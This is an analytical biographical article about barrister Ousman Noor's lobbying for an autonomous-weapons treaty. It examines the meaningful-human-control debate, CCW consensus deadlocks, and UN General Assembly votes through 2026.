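# Ousman Noor and the campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons

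## Who Ousman Noor is and how the talks he lobbied work

Ousman Noor is a British human rights barrister who lobbied governments for a treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets by themselves once someone has switched them on. From 2020 to 2023 he was Government Relations Manager of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants a treaty to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate all the others. He lobbied mainly in Geneva, where states have discussed these weapons since 2014, and sometimes at the UN General Assembly in New York. The coalition gave him notice in October 2023, in a dispute over messages about Gaza that he had sent to diplomats.

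The length of his service comes from Noor himself. On 30 October 2023 he told the coalition's members that he had worked there for "over 3 years", in an email that Poulson (2023), in *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots fired its government relations manager*, printed in full. Other documents narrow the start to the late summer of 2020. The coalition advertised the post, then a new one, that June and took applications until 27 July, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Job Announcement* (2020). By 21 September he was addressing diplomats: Noor (2020), in *Statement to the CCW GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, told them he was attending for the first time. (The published copy bears the date 2019, which must be a misprint, since he talks about the COVID-19 pandemic in it.)

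### A career in immigration detention

Noor qualified as a barrister in 2010 and practised in London for nine or ten years, mostly in immigration, asylum and human rights law. Rose (2026), in *Barrister cleared of misconduct for pro-Hezbollah tweet*, reports that he worked at Garden Court Chambers and later at his own firm, and moved to Geneva in 2019. The misconduct charge concerned a post of June 2024, after Noor had left the coalition, in which he backed Hezbollah's use of force against the Israeli army. A disciplinary tribunal dismissed it in 2026.

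Most of his legal work was for people in immigration detention. The Home Office, the British interior ministry, can hold migrants and asylum seekers without a trial or a court order, and the law sets no time limit. In 2017 it was detaining about 30,000 people a year, according to the Bar Council, which represents barristers in England and Wales. In July 2014 Noor founded the Habeas Corpus Project, a charity that took on detainees who could not afford a lawyer and whom legal aid firms had turned away. It ran free clinics, including one at the Yarl's Wood removal centre, asked courts to review detention decisions, and trained others to bring such claims. The Bar Council says the charity advised or represented over 250 detainees between 2015 and 2017.

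The charity relied on grants, donations and a round of crowdfunding. It stopped taking cases on 9 December 2016, fifteen months after the barristers' regulator authorised it. Noor attributed this to a lack of funding and "exhaustion on my part", according to Legal Futures' *BSB-regulated pro bono charity folds due to lack of cash* (2017).

One of its cases, that of Mr Ilori, continued after it ended. Mr Ilori, a Nigerian asylum seeker with no criminal convictions, had been in detention since February 2016. That May the Home Office received a report which it accepted as independent evidence that his injuries might have been caused by torture. Its own policy then allowed it to keep detaining him only in "very exceptional circumstances", but it held him until 31 January 2017, when it removed him to Nigeria. Legal aid lawyers had seen too little merit in his claim to take it, and the High Court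 at first called it "totally without merit", but Noor took it on without a fee and won.

Extracts from the judgment, published as *SSHD Not Entitled to Continue to Detain After Receiving Rule 35 Report*, describe the Home Office's errors. It first applied a definition of torture that it later admitted was invalid, so it did not ask whether the circumstances were exceptional. When it did ask, in July and August, it relied on a high risk that Mr Ilori would abscond. The judge found that the facts did not support a risk that high, and that it was irrational to call routine facts very exceptional. The detention had therefore been unlawful for eight months, and Mr Ilori was entitled to compensation. Noor did not win punitive damages, a claim he raised late and the judge thought unsustainable anyway. Both sides agreed that the first three months of detention were lawful, so the case was about whether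 officials had properly weighed Mr Ilori's individual circumstances when they kept him locked up after the report. Years later Noor complained that autonomous weapons remove "case sensitive" judgement from the use of force.

In 2017 he set up a commercial firm, King's Cross Barristers, to do much the same work for paying clients. He also taught immigration and asylum law one day a week at SOAS, a college of the University of London. He had his 30 students help detainees apply for exceptional case funding, a form of legal aid so hard to obtain that, as he put it, "you need a lawyer to get a lawyer". Legal Futures' *Asylum and detention specialist sets up BSB firm and law student project* (2017) reports that a partner charity could have sent the students four cases a week, but Noor agreed to one.

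### What a government relations manager does

Stop Killer Robots, the coalition that hired Noor, was formed in October 2012 and went public in 2013. Human Rights Watch, a New York-based advocacy group, coordinated it until 2021. A steering committee of member organisations, including Amnesty International, leads it. The coalition had about 165 member organisations in 65 countries when Noor joined and has since grown to more than 300, according to its *About Us* page. Many people in the coalition had worked on earlier campaigns that ended in treaties against landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons.

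Organisations like these may attend the Geneva talks and speak there, but they have no say in the decisions. A government has to propose anything they want, so the coalition needed someone to work on governments full time. In an interview with Jaay (2025), in *Ousman Noor on trial*, Noor said he was "basically a lobbyist for disarmament".

The job advertisement required the manager to stay in regular contact with diplomats at the UN missions in Geneva and New York, and with bodies such as the International Committee of the Red Cross. The manager would also speak for the coalition at meetings, draft its briefings and letters, and track changes in each country's position. The advertisement also asked for "policy coherence" among governments, which in practice means getting states that broadly agree to sign the same text. A joint statement by 30 states carries more weight than 30 separate speeches,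 and a resolution needs an agreed draft before anyone can vote on it. Noor was in New York from 8 to 14 October 2023, asking delegations to support a resolution that Austria had put forward.

In his first statement in Geneva, he told the delegates that the coalition had read every paper states had submitted that year, including some that the UN had not put online. He also said that a binding treaty was now "widely regarded" as the only effective answer. This was an advocate's summary, and a few paragraphs later he acknowledged that states were still asking in several of those papers whether existing law was enough.

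After each meeting, Noor reported the outcome to the coalition's members and the press. Stop Killer Robots' *Discussions at UN on Autonomous Weapon Systems Blocked by Russia* (2022), which he signed, is typical. It describes who held up the agenda, compares the written proposals, names the states behind a joint closing statement, and ends with what the coalition wanted next. He wrote these reports to persuade, but they are also a useful record because few outsiders could watch the meetings (at the one described here, even the live stream went off).

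### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, uses sensor data to select targets and apply force to them without further human intervention. Noor described the steps in a 2023 interview with RSIL, a Pakistani institute for international law. Sensors collect data from the surroundings, and software compares the data with a target profile, a description of the target that people set in advance. When the two match, the weapon fires. The person who activated it may know the profile well, but does not decide "where, when or against what" the weapon will apply force.

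His example was the Phalanx, a gun that navies mount on ships to shoot down incoming missiles. It detects a missile and opens fire within seconds, without a sailor choosing the target. A drone whose pilot watches a video feed and presses the trigger is not an autonomous weapon in this sense, no matter how much of the flying is automated.

The definition therefore includes equipment that armed forces have used for decades. The campaign began with a narrower one. In 2012 Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic called for a ban on "fully autonomous weapons", meaning robots that attack with no human input or with only limited supervision. Most people thought of these as weapons of the future. Noor still used the phrase in September 2020, when he called for a treaty to ban them. By 2023 he was using the wider definition and telling interviewers that he had no objection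 to the Phalanx. Because the wider definition covers weapons like the Phalanx, a treaty that uses it has to distinguish acceptable systems from unacceptable ones instead of banning them all.

The campaign also dropped "lethal" from its name for the subject, which is officially called "lethal autonomous weapons systems" in Geneva. Noor said that most states wanted the word removed and that the campaign agreed, because a weapon can be unlawful without being designed to kill. It might strike soldiers and civilians alike or cause injuries that serve no military purpose. If the treaty covered only lethal systems, a manufacturer could argue that a machine built to maim or blind fell outside it.

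He had a good precedent, since a protocol to the treaty under which the talks take place bans lasers designed to blind. But Poulson reports, citing Noor, that whether to drop "lethal" had been a major debate inside the coalition. The states' expert group keeps the word in its title and in 2025 was still discussing what it meant.

### How Geneva and New York decide

That treaty is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which opened for signature in 1981 and had 128 parties in 2026. Its main text applies two general rules of international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, which forbid indiscriminate attacks and weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. Separate protocols apply these rules to blinding lasers, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, explosives left behind after fighting, and weapons that wound with fragments X-rays cannot detect. A CCW agreement on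 autonomous weapons would most naturally be another protocol.

The parties meet once a year, and every five years they hold a larger review conference. In between, the Group of Governmental Experts holds the detailed discussions. Despite the name, its members are states, and diplomats do much of the talking. The group can only recommend a treaty to the parties, who would then have to agree to negotiate it.

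The CCW works by consensus at each of these stages, so any one state can block what all the others accept. The International Human Rights Clinic's *New Report Identifies More Effective Routes to Protecting Civilians, Avoiding Insecurity* (2022) gives this as the main reason for the lack of progress. Agendas, dates and the format of meetings also require consensus, so a government that dislikes where the talks are heading can object to those instead of arguing about weapons.

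Noor's first meeting, in September 2020, ran into this problem. Because of the pandemic, some delegates attended in person and others joined online. Russia stayed away, then objected to the arrangement and insisted that the meeting had "no official status". The dispute helped force the parties to postpone their November annual meeting at the last minute, and they did not settle the next year's dates and officers until April 2021, according to Human Rights Watch (2021).

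The General Assembly in New York has no such rule. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament and international security, includes every UN member and decides by majority vote, so one state cannot block a resolution. These resolutions do not oblige states to give up weapons, but the Assembly can use them to request reports, convene consultations or open treaty negotiations. It opened negotiations on the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons this way, and Human Rights Watch (2022) proposed the same route for autonomous weapons. Any resulting treaty would bind only the states that joined it. The Geneva group keeps largely to the law of armed conflict, whereas delegates to the First Committee have also raised human rights law, accidental escalation and the spread of the weapons to new users.

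### The talks up to 2020, and the camps they produced

The CCW took up the subject in 2013, after a UN investigator of unlawful killings, Christof Heyns, had urged states to act before the matter was "taken out of human hands". Brazil and France suggested the forum. Experts met informally from 2014 to 2016, and the review conference of December 2016 set up the Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in November 2017. Its main product before 2021 was a list of eleven guiding principles, adopted in 2019. *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025), a history and analysis for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, summarises the main ones: humanitarian law applies to these weapons as to any others, and people remain responsible for using them, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. Everyone could accept this, partly because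 the principles expressly left open whether a treaty should follow. The campaign was already impatient by March 2019, when its coordinator, Wareham (2019), complained in *Statement by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* that "a small group of states" was limiting the ambition of the majority.

Governments fall into three camps on that question. Most that have taken a position want a binding treaty; Noor counted 91 such governments in 2023 and named Pakistan as the first to ask for one. Others, including Russia, hold that existing humanitarian law is sufficient and that states need only apply it. A group of mostly Western allies prefers voluntary commitments, and in 2022 the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea jointly proposed non-binding principles and good practices.

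The last two positions overlap considerably, since a government that thinks the law is already adequate can endorse a list of good practices while giving up little. Some governments also have military reasons for holding these positions. *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*, in Arms Control Today, reported that Russia and the United States both had ambitious plans to add such weapons to their forces and were reluctant to accept meaningful limits on their use.

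## What the treaty should prohibit and what it should allow

In a 2023 interview with RSIL, Noor defended a two-tier treaty rather than a ban on all autonomous weapons. The treaty would prohibit systems that people cannot use with meaningful human control and systems that target people directly. Armed forces could keep other autonomous weapons, subject to rules on their use.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) similarly wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to regulate the rest. *Targeting people* (2019), a briefing note from the British disarmament group Article 36, had already argued for a separate ban on targeting people. The campaign has kept to its plan since Noor left, and Stop Killer Robots (2025) still asked the Group of Governmental Experts for prohibitions together with "positive obligations".

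Noor wanted prohibitions as well as rules because rules alone would leave "no red line". Any autonomous weapon would then be potentially acceptable, even one that nobody could control. His objection to machines that target people was largely a moral one, about human dignity.

### The Phalanx and the test for human control

Meaningful human control, the campaign's standard, means that people understand a weapon and limit what it does well enough to answer for its effects. Noor gave RSIL a list of factors to consider. The system should be predictable, understandable, explainable, reliable and traceable (so that people can work out afterwards why it fired). Its users should limit what it may target, how long it runs and how much force it applies. The operator should be trained well enough to know what would trigger it, and someone should be able to deactivate it to prevent an unlawful attack.

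The Phalanx, a ship-mounted gun, meets the requirements on the list because none of them requires a person to approve each shot. It targets incoming missiles, so the ban on targeting people does not affect it. It generally fires over open water, away from civilians, for a fixed period and within a limited range, and a trained person supervises it. Blanchard and Goussac recount that in 2012 Human Rights Watch and Harvard's clinic treated guns of this type as a sign of more autonomous weapons to come. By 2023 Noor was using one as his model of an acceptable weapon.

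As a contrasting case, he described a system used among civilians with no limits on its targets, running time or force. He said it was "probably" not under meaningful human control and that a treaty should prohibit systems of this type.

But that example describes a way of using a weapon as much as a type of weapon. A careless crew could leave a Phalanx running in a busy port, and a careless commander could launch a well-designed drone without setting any limits. A ban on a type of weapon can stop a factory from making it, while a rule about use binds only the people who already have it. Noor's formula covers systems that "cannot be used" with meaningful human control. Read strictly, it would mainly cover weapons that give users no way to set limits, or whose behaviour nobody can predict.

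### Cases in between

Suppose the ship is in harbour. The gun has the same targets, crew and time limit, but stray rounds may now land on a town. This risk counts against the gun under Noor's factors, but the factors don't establish whether the risk is enough for the gun to fail. A missile that gets through might kill more people than the stray rounds would.

The time limit is just as hard to judge, because Noor wanted a fixed duration but gave no figure. A crew that switches the gun on for one attack would clearly comply, but it is unclear whether leaving it on for a month's patrol would.

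The other prohibition in Noor's treaty, on targeting people "directly", would apparently still allow a machine to kill soldiers as long as they were inside a vehicle. If the gun fires at a crewed aircraft instead of a missile, it is still reacting to an object, so it does not seem to target a person directly, although the pilot will die. The same is true of a weapon that targets tanks.

On land, the machine may also mistake one object for another. Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* argues that the duty to verify a target applies to the particular object under attack, not to its category. Mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets, but a sensor may mistake an ice-cream van for one. A commander who sends a weapon to look for launchers in a small area for two hours has set the limits Noor asked for but has not verified any individual target. This matters less at sea, because few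 other objects fly at a warship as fast as a missile does.

Some software performs very reliably in tests even though nobody can explain its individual choices. Noor described his list as factors to consider and did not rank them, so two governments could apply it in good faith to the same weapon and disagree. The list is enough to distinguish the Phalanx from an unlimited weapon in a city. For most weapons between those two, negotiators would have to add more definite limits, such as permitted types of target or maximum running times.

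### Would a treaty stop cheap copies?

Noor's most urgent argument was that autonomous weapons would spread beyond the armies that develop them. He told RSIL that once states permit them and mass production starts, armed groups and individuals will have them too. He imagined an assassin programming one to wait outside someone's workplace, and a killer using one in a school against children of a particular skin colour. He said the states investing now might gain an advantage in the short term, but no state would have one in the long term because the technology and software would be "available everywhere".

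The prediction is plausible, at least for weapons aimed at people. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) warns that states and armed groups may acquire, modify or misuse these weapons, and that criminals or terrorists may obtain them. It bases this warning on experience with other weapons.

It is much less clear whether a treaty would prevent this. Armed groups do not join treaties, and no treaty can recall software that is already widely available. A treaty could reduce the supply of ready-made weapons, which factories test and produce in quantity and armies then sell, lose or leave behind. That would hinder groups that buy or capture their weapons much more than someone who loads free software onto a commercial drone. It would also depend on the large producers joining, and they are among the states least willing to do so.

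Stop Killer Robots' *Negotiating a Treaty on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a briefing from Noor's time, answers this last point by arguing that a treaty would change norms even in states that stay out at first. It cites earlier weapons treaties, such as those on mines and cluster munitions, which gained many members after they entered into force. This shows that reluctant states sometimes join later, but not that they behave differently while they remain outside.

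Noor's claim that no state would keep an advantage is the weakest part of his argument. Blanchard's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* lists reasons why armies want these weapons: they can work without a radio link, make up for a shortage of soldiers, and be cheap enough to lose. A state that can build more of them would still benefit in these ways even if its enemies had the same software.

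### Is existing law enough?

Russia argued against new rules in September 2026, at a meeting to prepare the CCW's review conference. *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript from the United Nations, records its delegate saying that international law already applies fully to weapons that use AI and that Russia saw no "convincing arguments" for further restrictions or prohibitions. Russia accepted that human control was important for obeying the law, but wanted each state to decide its form. It also saw "big advantages" in the weapons, which it thought could reduce harm. The United States also considers existing law sufficient, according to a Reuters report of March 2026 carried by ThePrint.

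RSIL had put a version of the point about reducing harm to Noor, quoting the UN investigator Christof Heyns, who had acknowledged that robots would not kill out of revenge, panic or prejudice. Noor replied that people would program them, and could program one to kill everyone of a certain ethnicity in a given place. That is true, but it does not address armies that intend to obey the law but whose frightened soldiers shoot civilians by mistake. Noor offered no evidence on whether machines would make fewer such mistakes.

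Noor's side has better replies on the law itself. An attack must be directed at a "specific military objective", and SIPRI (2023) notes that experts disagree about whether a whole class of targets can count as one. Autonomous weapons usually work from a description of a class, so the disagreement affects nearly all of them. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the Group of Governmental Experts, told Reuters that some states want new rules to close gaps in accountability, since the law places obligations on states and individuals, not machines. The campaign's briefing adds that police and border guards might also use such weapons outside armed conflict.

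Russia's argument works fairly well against one half of the two-tier treaty. International humanitarian law already forbids weapons whose effects nobody can limit, so prohibiting them again would mostly spell out an existing duty. That may still be worth doing. Austria warned the same meeting of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations", which one would expect if every state chose its own form of control. A ban on using autonomous weapons to target people would be a new rule, because the law generally allows soldiers to attack enemy soldiers. Russia would have to show that this rule is unnecessary, but in its working paper the ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not seriously risk attacking civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering.

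### "They are already here"

RSIL also asked Noor whether it was too late to prohibit weapons that armies were already using, and mentioned a Turkish-made drone in Libya that UN experts reported on in 2021. Noor was already proposing to regulate long-standing systems such as the Phalanx rather than prohibit them.

For the others, landmines are an encouraging precedent. ICRC (2026) points out that states first restricted anti-personnel mines and later banned them. But it also notes that some of the most effective bans, including the one on blinding lasers, came before the weapons were in wide use. So states can still prohibit a weapon once armies have it, though this probably gets harder every year.

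### Is "meaningful human control" too vague?

Even supporters have conceded part of this objection. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), writing for a group of academics who campaign against autonomous weapons, treated the phrase as a "placeholder" that still needed precise content.

Singapore made a more practical complaint in the expert group's final session, which opened on 31 August 2026. One proposal would have required people to keep the ability to give effect to their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". According to United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another automatic transcript, Singapore's delegate said that this implied constant human control and contradicted the idea of autonomy. The delegate said that in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds, nobody could intervene meaningfully. On that reading, the Phalanx would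 fail, although Noor had thought it would pass easily.

The ICRC replied in the same debate that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a particular attack, not necessarily the weapon itself. This is close to what Noor had in mind, and it would allow the Phalanx, whose crew controls the effects by choosing where and when to switch it on. The states in the room were still arguing about what human control meant, although Panama's delegate denied that it was "new or vague" after more than ten years of discussion. The ICRC itself said that the draft's safeguards set no maximum area or running time.

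A legal standard can be vague and still be acceptable. Commanders already have to judge whether the civilian harm they expect from an attack is excessive, although the law sets no numerical threshold. But courts will rarely examine the target settings of an autonomous weapon, so each army would mostly interpret the standard for itself. That makes it more important for the treaty to list measures in detail and make them compulsory. Bangladesh complained in the same session that phrases such as "can limit" risked turning essential safeguards into options.

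### Blanchard's false choice

Alexander Blanchard, a researcher at SIPRI, argued in 2026 that the talks were stuck on the single question of whether to negotiate a binding treaty, which he called a "ban or bust" mentality. For their report, he and Netta Goussac had interviewed officials from every UN regional group in confidence. They found that governments were also weighing how restrictive the rules should be, whether they should cover human rights and security, and whether to take one large step or several small ones. Governments rarely explain this in public. Blanchard thinks that "something might be better than nothing", because non-binding declarations or guidance can also influence states and prepare the way for law later.

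Noor would have left many autonomous weapons legal, so "ban or bust" is a poor description of what he wanted to prohibit. It better describes his insistence on a treaty. In its briefing, the campaign considers a code of conduct, a political declaration and national reviews, but prefers binding law because it is more durable. Some of the policymakers Blanchard describes share the worry behind this preference, that a modest agreement would use up the chance of a stronger one.

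The events of September 2026 lend some support to both sides. States that disagreed about a treaty agreed on a substantial text once they had left open what kind of instrument it was for, much as Blanchard would have expected. They reached agreement partly by deleting things that Noor had thought essential.

### What the expert group agreed in September 2026

The Group of Governmental Experts had worked since 2024 on a "rolling text", a draft that its chair kept revising. The draft followed the two-tier idea, prohibiting some weapons and setting requirements for the rest. An early version, from November 2024, was closer to Noor's position than the later ones. It would have prohibited autonomous weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement", according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

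By December 2025 this was no longer among the prohibitions. That month's version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), prohibits using weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or cause unnecessary suffering, and weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. It describes "context-appropriate human judgement and control" as "needed" and as something states "should ensure". The measures for ensuring it are still much like Noor's list. They include limits on types of target, duration, area and number of engagements, and a way to deactivate the weapon. Another part of the draft calls for trained operators. By July 2026 the draft also required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, according to the ICRC's working paper.

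Those four words were cut from the text at the last session. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes, and that the final text also no longer mentions ethics or the design and development of weapons. Of the five qualities Noor had named, only understanding remains. In den Bosch told the preparatory meeting that people must be able to understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects.

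The phrase "human judgment and control" also became "control and human judgment". Israel supported the new order because the old one could suggest that a person must supervise the weapon while it operates. Britain argued that control by humans is only one of the controls an armed force uses. In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the session, Bonnie Docherty had asked states to keep the word "human" attached to both judgment and control. A third United Nations transcript shows that, just before the group adopted the text, Türkiye said the new phrase set no standard beyond existing law. A government that thinks existing law is enough could therefore accept the text without changing anything.

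The definition, however, is broad. It covers any system capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target, with loss of life, without intervention by its operator. The chair explained that the system's purpose does not matter and that a weapon choosing for itself within a class of targets is included, so a Phalanx that could shoot down a crewed aircraft would presumably count. Aurel Sari warns in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the wording may even cover separate sensors and computers that are merely able to feed information to such a weapon.

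The text does not ban targeting people. In August the ICRC had proposed such a ban, covering weapons triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. It also wanted to limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The use of other objects can change, so a bus that has carried soldiers may be carrying civilians again by the time the weapon strikes.

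Human Rights Watch wanted the ban too, but Docherty told the group that this and other improvements "can wait for negotiations". This was a reasonable concession if negotiations were about to start, since a weak draft is easier to strengthen than to replace. But in November the parties left open whether any future rules would be binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), an article published on its law blog on 3 December, called on states to return to the question of banning weapons that target people.

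## Whether a treaty can be made by consensus in Geneva or needs a vote elsewhere

Russia and the United States were able to get those passages cut in September 2026 because any single state can block a decision in the CCW. Noor had argued since 2022 that this rule made a treaty impossible in Geneva, and that the states wanting one should negotiate it where they could outvote the rest. No such negotiations have begun. Meanwhile, states in the CCW have agreed on more than he thought they could, though still not on binding rules.

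### Noor's case against the consensus rule

At the CCW's December 2021 review conference, most parties asked for a binding instrument. Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States opposed one, according to Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022), and the conference agreed only to more talks about "possible measures".

The next meeting, in March 2022, lost two of its five days because Russia refused to adopt the agenda. Russia's representatives had not been able to travel to Geneva, ostensibly because of sanctions over the invasion of Ukraine. The chair, the Brazilian ambassador Flávio Damico, then made the meeting informal so that the other delegations could talk. Noor noted in his report for Stop Killer Robots that the rival proposals had much in common on limiting weapons by time, area and type of target, and differed mainly on whether the limits should be binding. He wrote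 of "a growing sense that an alternative process of legal development is now inevitable", meaning one with different rules of procedure.

Noor was much less guarded in July. Damico had circulated a draft with prohibitions and detailed limits, and for four days nearly every delegation except Russia's worked on it constructively. On the last afternoon, with less than an hour left, Damico came back from private talks with a new draft without the prohibitions or the detailed limits. The delegates moved to a room without interpreters or live streaming, where Russia refused all further amendments, even grammatical corrections. Everyone accepted the text at ten that evening. In his report for Stop Killer Robots, *Russia leads an assault on progress at UN discussions* (2022), Noor called the CCW "a failed forum" in which progress was "impossible". He wrote that states that insisted on staying there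 were "complicit in the deadlock".

In November the parties decided that the expert group would meet for 10 days in 2023, as Russia wanted, although most had supported 20. Russia also asked the chair to remove the non-governmental organisations from the closing session. Damico had refused the same request in July, but the chair of this meeting complied, as Noor reported in Stop Killer Robots' *States adopt vacuous CCW report on killer robots* (2022).

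These are an advocate's accounts, and the last one covers several hours that the campaigners spent outside the room. Human Rights Watch gives much the same account of March and July, but it also belongs to the coalition. I put less weight on Russia than Noor did. In July, the United States, Britain and Canada defended the campaigners' right to stay, but all three preferred voluntary commitments to a treaty. Even without Russia, any of them could have blocked negotiations, and at least the United States and Britain probably would have.

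### The meeting of May 2023

Stop Killer Robots' report on the next deadlock, *Convention on Conventional Weapons runs out of road* (2023), is unsigned, but Poulson attributes it to Noor. It describes in some detail how a draft lost its content.

Damico circulated the draft before the meeting opened on 15 May. It included a description of autonomous weapons, prohibitions based on human control, and a call for rules on developing and using the weapons. These were policy statements rather than legal rules. Fifty-two states supported the draft in a joint statement, and others called it a minimum.

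When the delegates turned to adopting a final report, the Red Cross and the non-governmental organisations could no longer comment. Russia interrupted the European Union several times, and in the end the EU did not get to speak. The formal meeting closed at six on Thursday evening, and Damico invited a selected group of states to continue in private. They talked all Friday, with no recording or live stream. Damico reopened the formal meeting at 5.50 p.m., ten minutes before its time ran out, and then returned to informal talks.

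The Red Cross and the campaigners came into the room for these, and Russia again asked for them to be removed. Many states objected, but this time Damico ruled that both groups had to leave. The remaining delegates finished at one in the morning.

The paragraph on prohibitions now said, in effect, that states must not use autonomous weapons that they cannot use lawfully. Noor called this "a meaningless tautology". The text accepted that control was necessary but did not explain what control required, and it left each state to decide whether to limit a weapon's targets and how long and where it could operate.

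He was right that the prohibition was a tautology, since it covered only weapons that were already unlawful. Still, the July 2022 report had contained no prohibition, and Russia had objected to including any, so Russia's acceptance of even an empty one was a small change in its position.

The 52 states had the same veto as Russia and could have refused the final text. But a meeting that ends without agreement delays a treaty by another year, which suits governments that don't want one. The consensus rule therefore gives those governments much more bargaining power than the governments that want a treaty, although it formally treats them equally.

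### Would the military powers be bound?

The best argument for staying in Geneva is that a treaty made without the military powers may bind only states that lack autonomous weapons. Those powers take part in the CCW, and even a weak text they accepted there might restrain an army that has the weapons, which a stronger text they ignored would not do.

The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons illustrates the problem, because the nuclear-armed states declined to take part in the negotiations. Human Rights Watch counts this as an advantage, because their absence "eliminated opposition to ambitious treaty provisions". That is true, but it tends to support the objection, since the states at the conference had no nuclear weapons to give up and could therefore agree quickly.

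Landmines are a better precedent for the campaign. The CCW's first review conference, in the mid-1990s, tightened its rules on mines but fell far short of a ban. In October 1996, 75 states met in Ottawa, and Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged them to come back by the end of 1997 to sign a treaty. Only states that declared they wanted a treaty by that date could take full part in the final negotiations. Others could only observe. The rules allowed a two-thirds majority to decide matters of substance, though nobody had to call a vote. The states adopted the treaty in September 1997, and by 2022 it had 164 parties, which had destroyed more than 55 million mines. China, Russia and the United States never joined.

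Norway used the same method for cluster munitions. It announced a separate process on the last day of the CCW's 2006 review conference, which had failed to agree on negotiations. In May 2008, 107 states adopted the treaty. More than half of the countries that stockpiled the weapons took part in the process, as did two thirds of those that had made or used them.

Both treaties worked because many states that owned the weapons were willing to give them up, though Lithuania has since left both treaties and four other countries near Russia have left the mine treaty. States seem less likely to give up autonomous weapons. In early 2023, Just Security's *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations* listed ten countries that were investing heavily in military AI to develop such weapons, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel.

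On the other hand, if Noor was right that the technology would become "available everywhere", many states without autonomous weapons today will have them in ten years, and a treaty they joined now would bind them before they had much to lose by it. Stop Killer Robots pointed out in November 2025 that some states with a declared military interest in the weapons already support negotiations.

The CCW's advantage is also smaller than it sounds, because each party chooses which protocols to join. In 2022 the convention had 126 parties, but each of its five protocols had between 96 and 119. A military power can use its veto to weaken a protocol and then decline to join it.

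Moving the talks to the General Assembly would not necessarily end the secrecy that Noor also complains about. The states negotiating the nuclear ban settled its final wording in closed meetings, without the Red Cross or the campaigners.

### Building support outside Geneva

In October 2022, 70 states delivered a joint statement on autonomous weapons at the General Assembly. Noor cited it the following month as progress outside the CCW, without claiming any part in it. The statement is unlikely to have committed anyone to a treaty, since the United States had joined it.

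Four months later, Noor made the same point against the United States, which had published a political declaration on 16 February 2023 during a conference on military AI in The Hague. The declaration set out non-binding guidelines for the responsible use of AI and autonomy by armed forces. In a tweet quoted by Gizmodo, Noor called it "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years".

He gave his reasons in a signed article, Stop Killer Robots' *USA announces feeble Political Declaration* (2023). The declaration prohibited nothing and did not specify which limits on time, area or force a weapon needed. The United States had already gone further at the CCW, where its joint proposal with five allies recognised that states must prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. This comparison is a fair criticism, but the tweet is an exaggeration, since Russia had opposed any prohibitions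 or regulations the previous July, and Noor himself had written the report about it.

A week later, Costa Rica hosted a conference of nearly every government in Latin America and the Caribbean. More than 30 of them adopted the Belén Communiqué, which calls for the "urgent negotiation" of a binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations. It mentions "other multilateral fora" besides the CCW but does not say where the negotiations should take place. Noor had written in his article on the American declaration that the communiqué was expected. According to Poulson, he also created a WhatsApp group that included diplomats from five countries for an event the campaign held in Costa Rica that month.

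Luxembourg held its own conference in April. In September the Caribbean Community (CARICOM) met in Trinidad and Tobago, with the campaign as a partner, and adopted a declaration that matches Noor's two-tier treaty on almost every point, including the ban on weapons that target people. The campaign's account, Stop Killer Robots' *Historic Declaration Adopted at CARICOM Conference* (2023), does not mention Noor, but it shows that the campaign next wanted the Caribbean governments to sponsor and vote for a General Assembly resolution. Five CARICOM members were among the 43 states that sponsored the resolution that autumn.

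Manila, Freetown and Vienna hosted further conferences after the coalition had given Noor notice.

### The votes in New York

The Austrian resolution that Noor lobbied for in October 2023 was the campaign's own proposal, according to Poulson. Computer Weekly (2023) reported that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the Red Cross jointly asked states that month to conclude a treaty by 2026. The resolution only put the subject on the next year's agenda and asked Guterres to collect governments' views in a report. Stop Killer Robots acknowledged in *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023) that it did not "go far enough to call for negotiations".

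The First Committee adopted the resolution on 1 November 2023, days after Noor's notice, by 164 votes to 5 with 8 abstentions. The full General Assembly votes again on what the committee has approved, and in December it voted 152 to 4 with 11 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). Ten fewer states recorded a vote in December, so the lower figure does not mean that a dozen governments turned against the resolution.

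In 2024, by contrast, support grew between the committee and the full Assembly. The committee voted 161 to 3 with 13 abstentions, and the total in favour rose to 166 in the Assembly when five more states, including Botswana and Grenada, voted for the resolution, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*. Stop Killer Robots' *Latest news* (2026) gives the committee's later votes as 156 to 5 with 8 abstentions in 2025, and 163 in favour on 29 October 2026.

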